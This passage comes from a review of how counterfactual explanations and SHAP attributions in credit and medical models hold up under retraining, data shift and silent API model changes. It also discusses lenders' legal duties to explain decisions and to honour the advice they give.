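|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 0% | 4% |
| German Credit | 36% | 56% | 0% | 6% |
| Seizure | 64% | 77% | 2% | 13% |
| HELOC | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 48% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Warfarin | 35% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Across the paper's five ordinary search methods, the new seed invalidated more counterfactuals than the missing record did in 23 of 29 comparisons, and fewer in five. Four of those five were on Warfarin. The Warfarin networks had one hidden layer, while the others had two or three. This may have reduced the seed's influence, but the experiment doesn't test that.

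Retraining without one of the 22,500 records invalidated a surprising 27 percent of the counterfactuals on the Taiwanese data. The missing record may not be the whole cause. These networks learn from small batches, usually in shuffled order, and shuffling 22,499 records doesn't give the same order as shuffling 22,500 and skipping one, so the new network may have seen different batches throughout training. Retraining on the full data with the same starting weights and a different order would show how much of the 27 percent comes from the order alone.

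The results also depend on one original network per dataset. If that network had an unusual decision boundary, all 200 of its replacements would differ from it in the same places, and training more replacements wouldn't reveal the problem.

Stable Neighbor Search removed most of the invalidation but required larger changes from people. The average distance from the original input rose from 0.11 to 1.71 on HELOC and from 2.65 to 4.68 on the Taiwanese data.

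Distance alone doesn't explain the improvement, because it was only weakly linked to invalidation. The team also tested projected gradient descent, a search method from research on inputs designed to fool a model. On the Taiwanese data, its counterfactuals averaged a distance of 0.75 from the original inputs, yet a new seed invalidated 24 percent of them, compared with 72 percent for Wachter's method at a distance of 2.65. On the seizure data, the shorter changes failed more often, 94 percent of the time at a distance of 1.36 and 77 percent at 8.23.

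### Seeds, deletions and shifted data

*Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriTraCER, which trains a classifier together with a second network that generates its counterfactuals. During training, it penalises each counterfactual for the worst score it could receive from any classifier that has similar weights and still gives the applicant the original decision.

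They compared it with three other methods, including CounterNet, which also trains the two networks together but without the penalty. For each type of update, they trained ten models and tested each model's counterfactuals on the other nine. The table shows the share that remained valid. The update they call "leave-one-out" removes a random 1 percent of the data rather than a single record, which is about 300 records for the Taiwanese credit data. The student data come from the Open University, and the task is to predict who will pass an online course.

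| Method | HELOC: new seed | HELOC: 1% removed | Taiwanese credit: new seed | Taiwanese credit: 1% removed | Students: new seed | Students: 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTraCER | 93% | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| CounterNet | 92% | 91% | 82% | 96% | 92% | 97% |
| ROAR | 88% | 88% | 44% | 88% | 93% | 95% |
| Stable Neighbor Search | 90% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The new seed invalidated more counterfactuals than the deletions did in nine of the 12 comparisons, but most of the gaps are small. VeriTraCER's 86 percent on HELOC has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the apparent reversal there could be due to chance. The clearest difference is for ROAR on the Taiwanese data, where twice as many counterfactuals survived the deletions as survived a new seed.

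The team tested data shift on two other datasets. They first trained on fetal heart recordings that doctors had classed as normal or suspect, then added the pathological recordings under the same label as the suspect ones. For the World Health Organization life-expectancy data, they again added the years from 2012 onwards. On the heart recordings, VeriTraCER kept 98.7 percent of its counterfactuals valid, CounterNet 98.1 percent, ROAR 57 percent and Stable Neighbor Search 41 percent. On the life-expectancy data, VeriTraCER kept 99.5 percent valid, CounterNet 96.7 percent, ROAR 88 percent and Stable Neighbor Search 85 percent.

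The fall to 41 percent is striking because Stable Neighbor Search lost almost no counterfactuals on the heart recordings when Black and colleagues changed the seed or removed a record. Their data included pathological cases from the start. Adding a new type of patient may therefore invalidate more counterfactuals than a test with new seeds would suggest, although the two research teams also used different networks.

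These results don't show whether data shift or new seeds affect explanations more, because Meyer, Zhang and colleagues tested the two on different datasets. In the shift test, they also fine-tuned the old network instead of retraining it from scratch.

VeriTraCER's counterfactuals required much larger changes. On the heart recordings, they were more than six times as far from the original inputs as those from Stable Neighbor Search. VeriTraCER also replaces the lender's classifier with its own, so it can't explain a model the lender already uses.

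The paper reports the share of counterfactuals that could be certified to survive every small change in the weights. This share was 70 to 97 percent for VeriTraCER, depending on the dataset, and zero for ROAR and Stable Neighbor Search. Yet 80 to 98 percent of the counterfactuals from Stable Neighbor Search survived a new seed, so a counterfactual without a certificate can still be fairly safe in practice.

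### Protection against one update and exposure to another

Users of BetaRCE have to choose which kind of retraining its sample of models should cover. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024) introduced the method in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* and tested what happens when the user expects one kind of update and gets another. The updates they tested were new architectures, bootstrap samples of the training data and new seeds. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over several datasets, when BetaRCE started from counterfactuals generated by DiCE, a common search program. The target was 90 percent.

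| Models sampled by BetaRCE | Tested on new architectures | Tested on bootstrap samples | Tested on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures | 93.7% | 87.5% | 93.0% |
| Bootstrap samples | 92.7% | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| New seeds | 92.9% | 80.5% | 91.8% |

Bootstrap retraining was the hardest test in every row. Counterfactuals that BetaRCE had checked only against new seeds did worst on it. A lender that tests its advice by changing the seed could therefore overestimate how well the advice will hold when the training sample changes.

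BetaRCE also missed its target on bootstrap samples, even when it was set up for exactly that update. The authors attribute small shortfalls to the method's confidence level, which allows for occasional errors, but the search may also contribute. BetaRCE tries many candidates on the same 32 models and keeps one that passes. A candidate with a true survival rate of 85 percent has only a 0.55 percent chance of passing on all 32. If the search tried 500 such candidates and their results were independent, nearly three would pass by luck on average. Nearby candidates tend to get similar results, so the real effect is smaller. Checking the final counterfactual on a fresh set of models would correct for this effect.

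Stępka and colleagues applied three ordinary search methods to the Diabetes and HELOC data and found that new architectures never invalidated more counterfactuals than bootstrap samples or new seeds did. For one method on Diabetes, 94 percent of counterfactuals stayed valid under a new architecture but only 85 percent did under a new seed. This is puzzling because a network with a different number of units must also start from different weights.

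### Eight kinds of update

Kostrzewa and Zięba ran the broadest comparison. On each of four datasets (Breast Cancer, Diabetes, Wine Quality and HELOC), they trained five base networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each base network, they built 25 altered versions for each of eight kinds of update, or 4,000 in total. They generated counterfactuals for up to 250 rejected cases per base network, then tested them on all 200 of its altered versions.

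They also measured how much each kind of update changed the networks' outputs on ordinary test cases. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Kind of update | What changed | Prediction disagreement | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | Training records redrawn with replacement | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| New architecture | Width or depth of the network | 4.69% | 0.038 |
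| New seed | Starting weights | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Label changes | 1, 5 or 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| New training settings | Optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% | 0.028 |
| Added data | Training set enlarged by 5 to 20% | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Deleted data | 1, 5 or 10% of records removed | 1.87% | 0.014 |
| Bounded perturbation | Small random changes to the trained weights | 0.95% | 0.007 |

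The order partly reflects how large the researchers made each change. Deletion would presumably have ranked higher if they had removed half the records. A seed change can't be made larger or smaller, so it is a natural reference point. Deleting up to a tenth of the data changed fewer than half as many predictions as a new seed did, while redrawing the whole sample changed slightly more than a new seed.

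These networks train on all the records at every step, so a deletion can't change the order of the batches, as it may have done in Black and colleagues' experiment. The other updates reuse the base network's seed, which helps to separate their effects from that of new starting weights. This doesn't work for the new architectures, because the same seed gives different starting weights when the network has a different shape. Their disagreement rate is almost the same as a new seed's, so the change in width or depth may have added very little.

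Flipping labels changed the probabilities more than any other update but changed fewer decisions than a new seed. If 10 percent of labels flip at random, a case with a 95 percent chance of approval has an 86 percent chance under the altered labels, while a case at 50 percent stays there. Most probabilities move towards 50 percent without crossing it, so SHAP attributions can shrink even if every decision stays the same.

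### How the methods' rankings change

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods with two baselines: Wachter's method and a search for the nearest suitable training record. They ran RobX with two thresholds. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that survived, averaged over all eight kinds of update, and how far the counterfactuals were from the original cases. A distance of 1 means that, on average, features changed by their typical spread.

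| Method | Breast Cancer: survived | Breast Cancer: distance | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training record | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 1.10 | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9% | 1.23 | 92.7% | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
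| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

These averages combine very different results for different kinds of update. On Breast Cancer, 94 percent of APΔS's counterfactuals survived the small weight changes that its certificate covers, but only 16 percent survived a new architecture and 11 percent a new seed. With Wachter's method, which has no protection, 96 percent survived small weight changes and 50 percent survived a new seed. APΔS therefore did much worse than the unprotected method when the update fell outside its certificate.

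A survival rate of 11 percent is lower than expected for counterfactuals that merely sit on the boundary. About half of those would survive if new networks moved the boundary in either direction equally often. Instead, most new networks rejected the counterfactual, probably because the search for a small change had found a region that the original network accepted but most others did not.

APΔS did far better on HELOC, probably because of how the researchers set its safety margin. The margin was the largest weight change in trial updates on a small reserve of data. Each training step used eight records and usually moved a weight by no more than about 0.001. Breast Cancer's reserve of 57 records allows only eight steps, so its margin could hardly exceed 0.008, and was about 0.0076. HELOC's 829 records allow 104 steps, and its margin was about 0.048. APΔS therefore protected against weight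 changes about six times as large on HELOC because the dataset was bigger.

In a small test, Kostrzewa and Zięba tried to set a margin wide enough to cover networks trained with new seeds by measuring the distance to independently trained networks. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the margin rose to between 0.62 and 0.71, at least 80 times the original, and APΔS then found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried. A margin that wide also includes a great many useless networks.

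RNCE's certificate covered only weight changes of up to 0.005, but at least 95 percent of its counterfactuals survived for each kind of update on each dataset. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) had already tested this approach on networks retrained with extra data or with 1 percent of the records removed. On HELOC, 99 percent of RNCE's counterfactuals survived, compared with 83 percent of the nearest suitable training records, although RNCE's were only slightly further away. The certificate seems to have helped select stable points, even though it did not guarantee that they would survive retraining.

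RobX was the most reliable method, with at least 99.4 percent of its counterfactuals remaining valid in every test. But on the HELOC dataset, its balanced version required feature changes more than twice as large as Wachter's method did. The strict version made the changes another 43 percent larger and could barely improve reliability, because the balanced version already had almost no failures.

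Counterfactuals farther from the original input weren't always more likely to stay valid after an update. On HELOC, APΔS's counterfactuals required smaller changes than those from Wachter's method, yet nearly twice as many stayed valid. This agrees with Black and colleagues' results, which showed a weak link between distance and invalidation.

RobX did less well in an earlier test by Kostrzewa and colleagues, who compared two ways of retraining. One added new records to all the original training data, and the other used only records that the original model had never seen. For neural networks on HELOC, 92 percent of the counterfactuals from RobX with a low threshold stayed valid after retraining with added records, compared with 79 percent after retraining on unseen records alone. BetaRCE's results were almost identical, at 93 and 79 percent.

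That paper also calls the second update bootstrap retraining, but this update changes much more than the version in the table of eight updates. An ordinary bootstrap sample contains about 63 percent of the original records, whereas this one contains none. The result also depends on the threshold. With the highest threshold the researchers considered suitable, RobX kept 97 percent on HELOC after the harder update. A lender therefore can't rely on RobX's 99 percent without checking its own threshold and how much of its training data it will replace.

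For logistic regression on HELOC, RobX with the low threshold kept only 43 percent after either update. The similar rates suggest that something other than the new records, perhaps the training settings, made the replacement models differ from the original.

### People who receive no usable advice

A method can have a high survival rate because it fails to help the difficult cases. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report two other rates. Coverage is the share of requests for which the method returns a counterfactual, and base validity is the share of those counterfactuals that work on the current model. They calculate survival only for counterfactuals that work to begin with, so the share of people who receive lasting advice is

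$$\text{coverage} \times \text{base validity} \times \text{survival rate}$$

On Wine Quality, ROAR returned a counterfactual for every case, but only 72.8 percent of them worked on the current model. Of those, 93.1 percent survived an average update, so about 678 of every 1,000 requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after the update. The nearest-record baseline's counterfactuals all worked at the start and 82 percent survived, which is about 820 of every 1,000 requests, so ranking the methods by survival alone would wrongly put ROAR first.

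Low coverage can mislead in the same way. APΔS ran out of time on 9.6 percent of the Breast Cancer cases, which reduced its overall success from 58.5 to 53.1 percent. The problem is larger in Black and colleagues' experiment. On the Taiwanese data, a method that searches for realistic counterfactuals had an invalidation rate of 20 percent after retraining with a new seed, but it had found counterfactuals for only 14 percent of people, while Wachter's method found one for everybody. If the 14 percent were easier cases, the comparison makes the first method look more robust than it is.

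Studies also differ in whether counterfactuals that never worked count as failures. For neural networks on Diabetes, Kostrzewa and colleagues report that 77 percent of RobX's counterfactuals received the desired prediction after the harder update, but only 87 percent had received it from the original model. If the other 13 percent also failed on the new models, about 88 percent of the working counterfactuals survived the update, and some of the failures counted after the update were not caused by it.

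### Limits of the benchmark

The datasets in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark have 569 to 8,291 records and at most 30 features, all numerical. The networks have two layers of 32 units. The researchers left out decision trees because RNCE and APΔS need a neural network's weights, so the results may not carry over to a lender that uses boosted trees. They also allowed every feature to change, although a real applicant can't become younger or erase a late payment.

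The benchmark contains no natural data shift. The added records came from the same population as the originals, and the label changes were random, whereas a recession would raise defaults more among some borrowers than others. A low disagreement rate for added data therefore doesn't mean that next year's data will have little effect. The benchmark also tests each kind of update separately, while a scheduled retraining may change the records, seed and settings together. Training models with several seeds on each new sample would show whether the failures from each change add up or whether the same fragile counterfactuals fail each time.

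Testing five base networks is better than testing only one, as some studies do, because all the tests of one network's counterfactuals are affected by that network's peculiarities. On Diabetes, the survival rate for APΔS averaged 83.5 percent across the five networks, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so a study with one base network could easily have reported 77 or 90 percent.

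The disagreement rates can't replace a test of attributions, because interventional SHAP also depends on what the networks predict for unrealistic applicants. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on the altered networks. Researchers could explain each network's predictions for the same cases, keep the background data fixed, and compare top-k agreement across the eight kinds of update. The Diabetes data would suit a first test, because its eight features form only 256 groups. SHAP could evaluate all of them, which would eliminate explainer noise.

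## Explanations in deployed systems and the legal duties attached to them

Benchmarks show how explanations respond to updates that researchers make themselves, but there is much less evidence from deployed systems. No published study appears to compare the explanations that a lender or hospital gave before and after it replaced a model in use. Tiwari used real loan data but trained his own model on it. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) work at the bank JPMorgan, but *SHAPSHIFT* tests their monitoring method on public data.

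Some credit models minimise the cost of errors instead of their number, because a default on a large loan costs a lender more than one on a small loan. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit compared such models with ordinary ones on four public credit datasets. SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less stable for the cost-sensitive models, especially when one outcome was much rarer than the other. This points to a risk for working systems that use cost-sensitive models.

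One likely reason is that a few large loans dominate the training. Suppose a lender has 990 loans of £1,000 and 10 of £100,000, and weights each error by the size of the loan. Averages from the weighted data are about as noisy as averages from 39 equally weighted loans. A lender that adopts a model weighted this way to save money may see larger changes in its explanations the next time it retrains.

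### Monitoring with attributions

A lender finds out only months or years later whether a borrower repays, so it can't immediately measure its model's accuracy on new applicants. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring the attributions in the meantime. They compute SHAP values from the same model for new cases and for old cases held back from training, then train a second classifier to tell from those values alone whether a case is old or new.

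The measure of the classifier's success is its AUC, the probability that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of about 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the classifier has found no difference between old and new cases. If the AUC is clearly higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

In one of their examples, the model's prediction is the sum of two features. In the old data, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, with all values equally likely. In the new data, the two features swap ranges. Their sum has the same distribution as before, so a lender that monitored only its predictions would not notice the change. The table shows what happens to the attributions.

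| | Old data | New data, old background | New data, new background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Attribution to feature 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Attribution to feature 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The classifier can separate old cases from new ones perfectly (an AUC of 1) when the attributions use the old background data, but with refreshed background data the attributions look the same as before and there is no alarm. A lender that monitors attributions therefore has to keep the background fixed for monitoring, even if it refreshes the background for the explanations it sends to applicants.

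A simple check on each input would also have detected the swap. Attributions are more useful when the relationship between features changes but each feature's own distribution stays the same. Mougan and colleagues simulated 50,000 old and 50,000 new cases in which the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 and the outcome depended on their product. Tests on each input found no significant change, while tests on the SHAP values found very strong evidence of one. In an exact calculation, each feature is credited with half of the product, so its average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. Attributions also avoid false alarms from features that the model doesn't use, because those always get a value of 0.

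An alarm shows that the model is now responding to a different mix of cases, but not that its predictions have got worse. In the first example, if the outcome is still the sum of the two features, the model is as accurate as before despite an AUC of 1. If applicants look the same but a high income no longer protects against default as well as it did, the predictions get worse, but the SHAP values stay the same and the lender gets no warning. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that others have proved limits on detecting such a decline without outcome data, and they don't claim to overcome them.

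The test compares old and new data under one model, but a lender might also want to use it to compare two models on the same applicants. The linear classifier in the paper would be a poor choice for this. When the lender switches from model A to model B, the attributions to income and savings change from $(2x_1, 0)$ to $(0, 2x_2)$. Both features have an average attribution of 0 before and after, so a linear classifier has an AUC of 0.5 and misses the complete switch from income to savings. A decision tree would detect it, because one of the two attributions is always 0. Comparing each applicant's two explanations directly would be simpler than training either classifier.

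Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), uses the same kind of test to compare attributions between social groups. A lender could run that comparison before and after an update to check whether the new model treats the groups more differently than the old one did.

### Which applicants changed the predictions

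SHAPSHIFT traces a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population. A decision tree's average prediction depends only on the proportion of cases that go each way at each split. The method switches these proportions from their old values to their new ones and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order, as SHAP does with features.

Suppose a tree gives an approval score of 0.8 to employed applicants with high incomes, 0.4 to other employed applicants and 0.1 to everyone else. The share of employed applicants rises from 60 to 80 percent, and the share with high incomes rises from 50 to 60 percent. The average score rises from 0.40 to 0.532. Employment accounts for 0.104 of the increase and income for 0.028.

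If the lender has also replaced its model and the average score is now 0.60, it can run the old model on the new applicants to separate the two causes. The old model gives them an average of 0.532, so the new applicants account for 0.132 of the increase and the new model for the other 0.068.

For a neural network, Bewley and colleagues build a decision tree that divides the cases into groups. They choose the splits so that the network's average prediction within each group changes as little as possible between the two periods. They count any change within the groups as unexplained. They tested the method on 250 differences between US states and years in census data. For every type of model, less than 6 percent of the change in predictions was unexplained on average.

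An explanation can be incomplete even when the unexplained share is low, because a rise in one group can cancel a fall in another. The risk is greater for random forests, where the method tries every tree and keeps the one with the smallest unexplained share. In a breast-cancer example, the predicted malignancy rate fell by 25.3 percentage points between cases from January 1989 and later ones. The unexplained share ranged from 0.4 to 31.2 percent across the forest's 100 trees. The chosen tree attributed most of the fall to a single feature of the cells, but another tree with a similar score could have attributed it to a different feature.

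### Models behind a provider's interface

A company that rents a model through a provider's interface may not know when the model changes, which is a problem for every explanation method that works by querying the model. If LIME sends 5,000 queries for one explanation and the provider switches models halfway through, the explanation describes neither model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists reasons a provider might switch, such as saving money or rerouting requests when the chosen model is busy.

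The recent evidence comes from large language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider, for more than four months. Every hour, the team sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words or word fragments in the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the team looked for shifts far larger than an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

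They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details, although one added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 may have been minor. In one case, only the text attached to the probabilities changed. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

Many providers offer pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same. Some providers appear to keep their models much more stable than others. At the average rate, OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six changes during the period, but the team found none. They could have missed small changes, because their threshold was deliberately high.

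*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. It avoids word probabilities because only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed them. The team looks for prompts to which the model gives different first words on different tries, even on the setting that should always produce the most likely word. This happens when two words are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the answers stop varying.

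When two words are equally likely, the same one comes up three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single check proves little. The team used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had announced that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have gone on explaining the wrong model.

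Someone who can run a copy of the advertised model has a stronger test. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores an endpoint's replies with a local copy and allows for legitimate differences in how providers run the model. The test met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest endpoints. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a provider that answered 10 percent of them with another model.

None of these tests shows whether a change affects a particular explanation, so after an alarm the user still has to rerun the explanations and compare them. *You've Changed* (2025) makes a similar point about software built on language models, where a detector can show that the model has changed but not whether the change caused a fault in the application.

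The user of a rented credit model can check whether it has changed by storing a set of applications and resending them every day. Ordinary applications are a weak test, since models A and B agree on 95.5 percent of them. Counterfactuals are far more sensitive because they sit just across the decision boundary, much like the prompts with tied words. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single reversed decision proves that something has changed. Resending old counterfactuals also shows which people received advice that no longer works.

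### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that rejects an application to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender usually has 30 days to send this notice. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender replaces its model before sending the notice, the reasons must therefore describe the factors that the old model used.

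The notice must give a true account of the decision, but it doesn't have to contain advice. Under the commentary, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even if the notice doesn't say that the period was too short.

The commentary also allows lenders to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Lenders may calculate this average when they develop the system or while they use it. Choosing the average is the same as choosing the background data for SHAP, where a different average can turn a point in an applicant's favour into one against them. The commentary seems to allow any of these averages, so two accurate notices about the same decision could give different reasons.

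In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good, so the score alone could not explain the refusal.

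According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes a paragraph of the judgment that ties the explanation to a specific result, such as a credit profile.

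An explanation computed from a later model wouldn't meet this standard. Since people can ask for an explanation long after the decision, saving it when the decision is made is safer than archiving the model. To recompute SHAP values exactly, the lender would need the original background data as well as the model, and some people in that data may since have had their records deleted.

The Court adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual about the decision already made. Someone who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough may well treat the figure as a target for their next application, but the ruling does not oblige the lender to honour it. A lender can reduce the confusion by dating the statement and warning that the model may change.

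Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including decisions humans make with the system's help. It entitles the person affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing federation Leaseurope, notes that systems assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. This right, too, concerns a past decision and doesn't guarantee the result of a new application.

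The right in Article 86 appears to apply already, though its start date is not entirely clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and those for credit models now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all provisions without their own date.

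However, the postponed provisions include the rule that classifies credit models as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right before then. But the regulation's stated reason for the delay is the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a lender can explain its own decision without either. Until a court settles the question, it would be risky for a lender to assume that the duty hasn't started. The postponed rules also include AI vendors' duty to tell their customers how a system works, so a lender may have to explain a decision to an applicant before its vendor has to supply the information needed to do so.

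The amended Act also lets a system that is on the market before the new date stay there without meeting the postponed requirements until its design changes significantly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A new architecture seems more likely to count as such a change than retraining the same model on recent data. Some lenders may therefore put off large updates, which would keep their old explanations accurate for longer.

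### Should lenders have to honour their advice?

None of these laws requires a lender to approve an applicant who followed its advice but was then assessed by a new model. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders could promise this by contract, and legislators could make such a promise compulsory.

The best argument for a duty is that the lender controls the risk, because it decides when to update the model and can test its advice against likely new models. The applicant can do neither, and someone who works overtime for a year to reach an income target can't get that time back if the advice fails. Having to pay for failed advice would also give lenders more reason to choose robust counterfactuals.

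US law already has a similar rule. A company that uses credit-bureau data to select people for a "firm offer" of credit generally has to honour the offer if they still meet the criteria it used. The company must also keep those criteria on file for three years.

The main argument against a duty to honour earlier advice is that it would force lenders to make loans they expect to lose money on. Suppose a repaid loan earns £300 and a default costs £5,000, so the lender breaks even at a default risk of 5.7 percent. If the new model correctly puts an applicant's risk at 12 percent, the lender loses £336 on average by honouring the advice, and a default also harms the borrower.

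The strength of this argument depends on the reason for the update. A model retrained after a recession uses evidence about repayment that the old one didn't have. If only the random seed changed, both models learned from the same records and are about equally accurate, so the new model's rejection is no better founded than the old model's approval. A fair rule might require lenders to honour their advice unless they can show that new data justify the rejection.

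This would fit the broader proposal in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) that institutions should state and support the claim behind each important decision. If the justification fails, the institution might have to withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions that relied on it.

A harder problem is that following the advice may not have made the applicant more likely to repay. Neither A nor B is based on much evidence about people at the advised point $(0.1, -1)$. In König and colleagues' example, job applicants who automated their GitHub activity also met the model's criteria without becoming better programmers. A duty to honour such advice would require lenders to approve high-risk applicants. Lenders could respond by giving better advice, or they could stop giving any, which US law allows.

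Dutta and colleagues object that such a duty could also be unfair to similar applicants who have no letter of advice. An expiry date would limit this problem, and the lender could require that the applicant's other circumstances haven't worsened.

The cost may be modest in normal times. Suppose an update invalidates 100 of 400 counterfactuals, and one person in five follows the advice and reapplies. The new model then rejects 20 people whom the lender had promised to approve. At £336 each, honouring the advice costs £6,720, or about £17 for each of the 400 people who received it. In a recession, when the lender has less money to spare, the number of rejections and the loss per loan could both rise, which would make an open-ended promise more expensive.

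A duty to warn people would cost the lender much less. On the day of the update, the lender could run all 400 stored counterfactuals through the new model and write to the 100 people whose advice no longer works. The letter wouldn't make up for the effort they had already made, but it would stop them from continuing to work toward a target that no longer counts.
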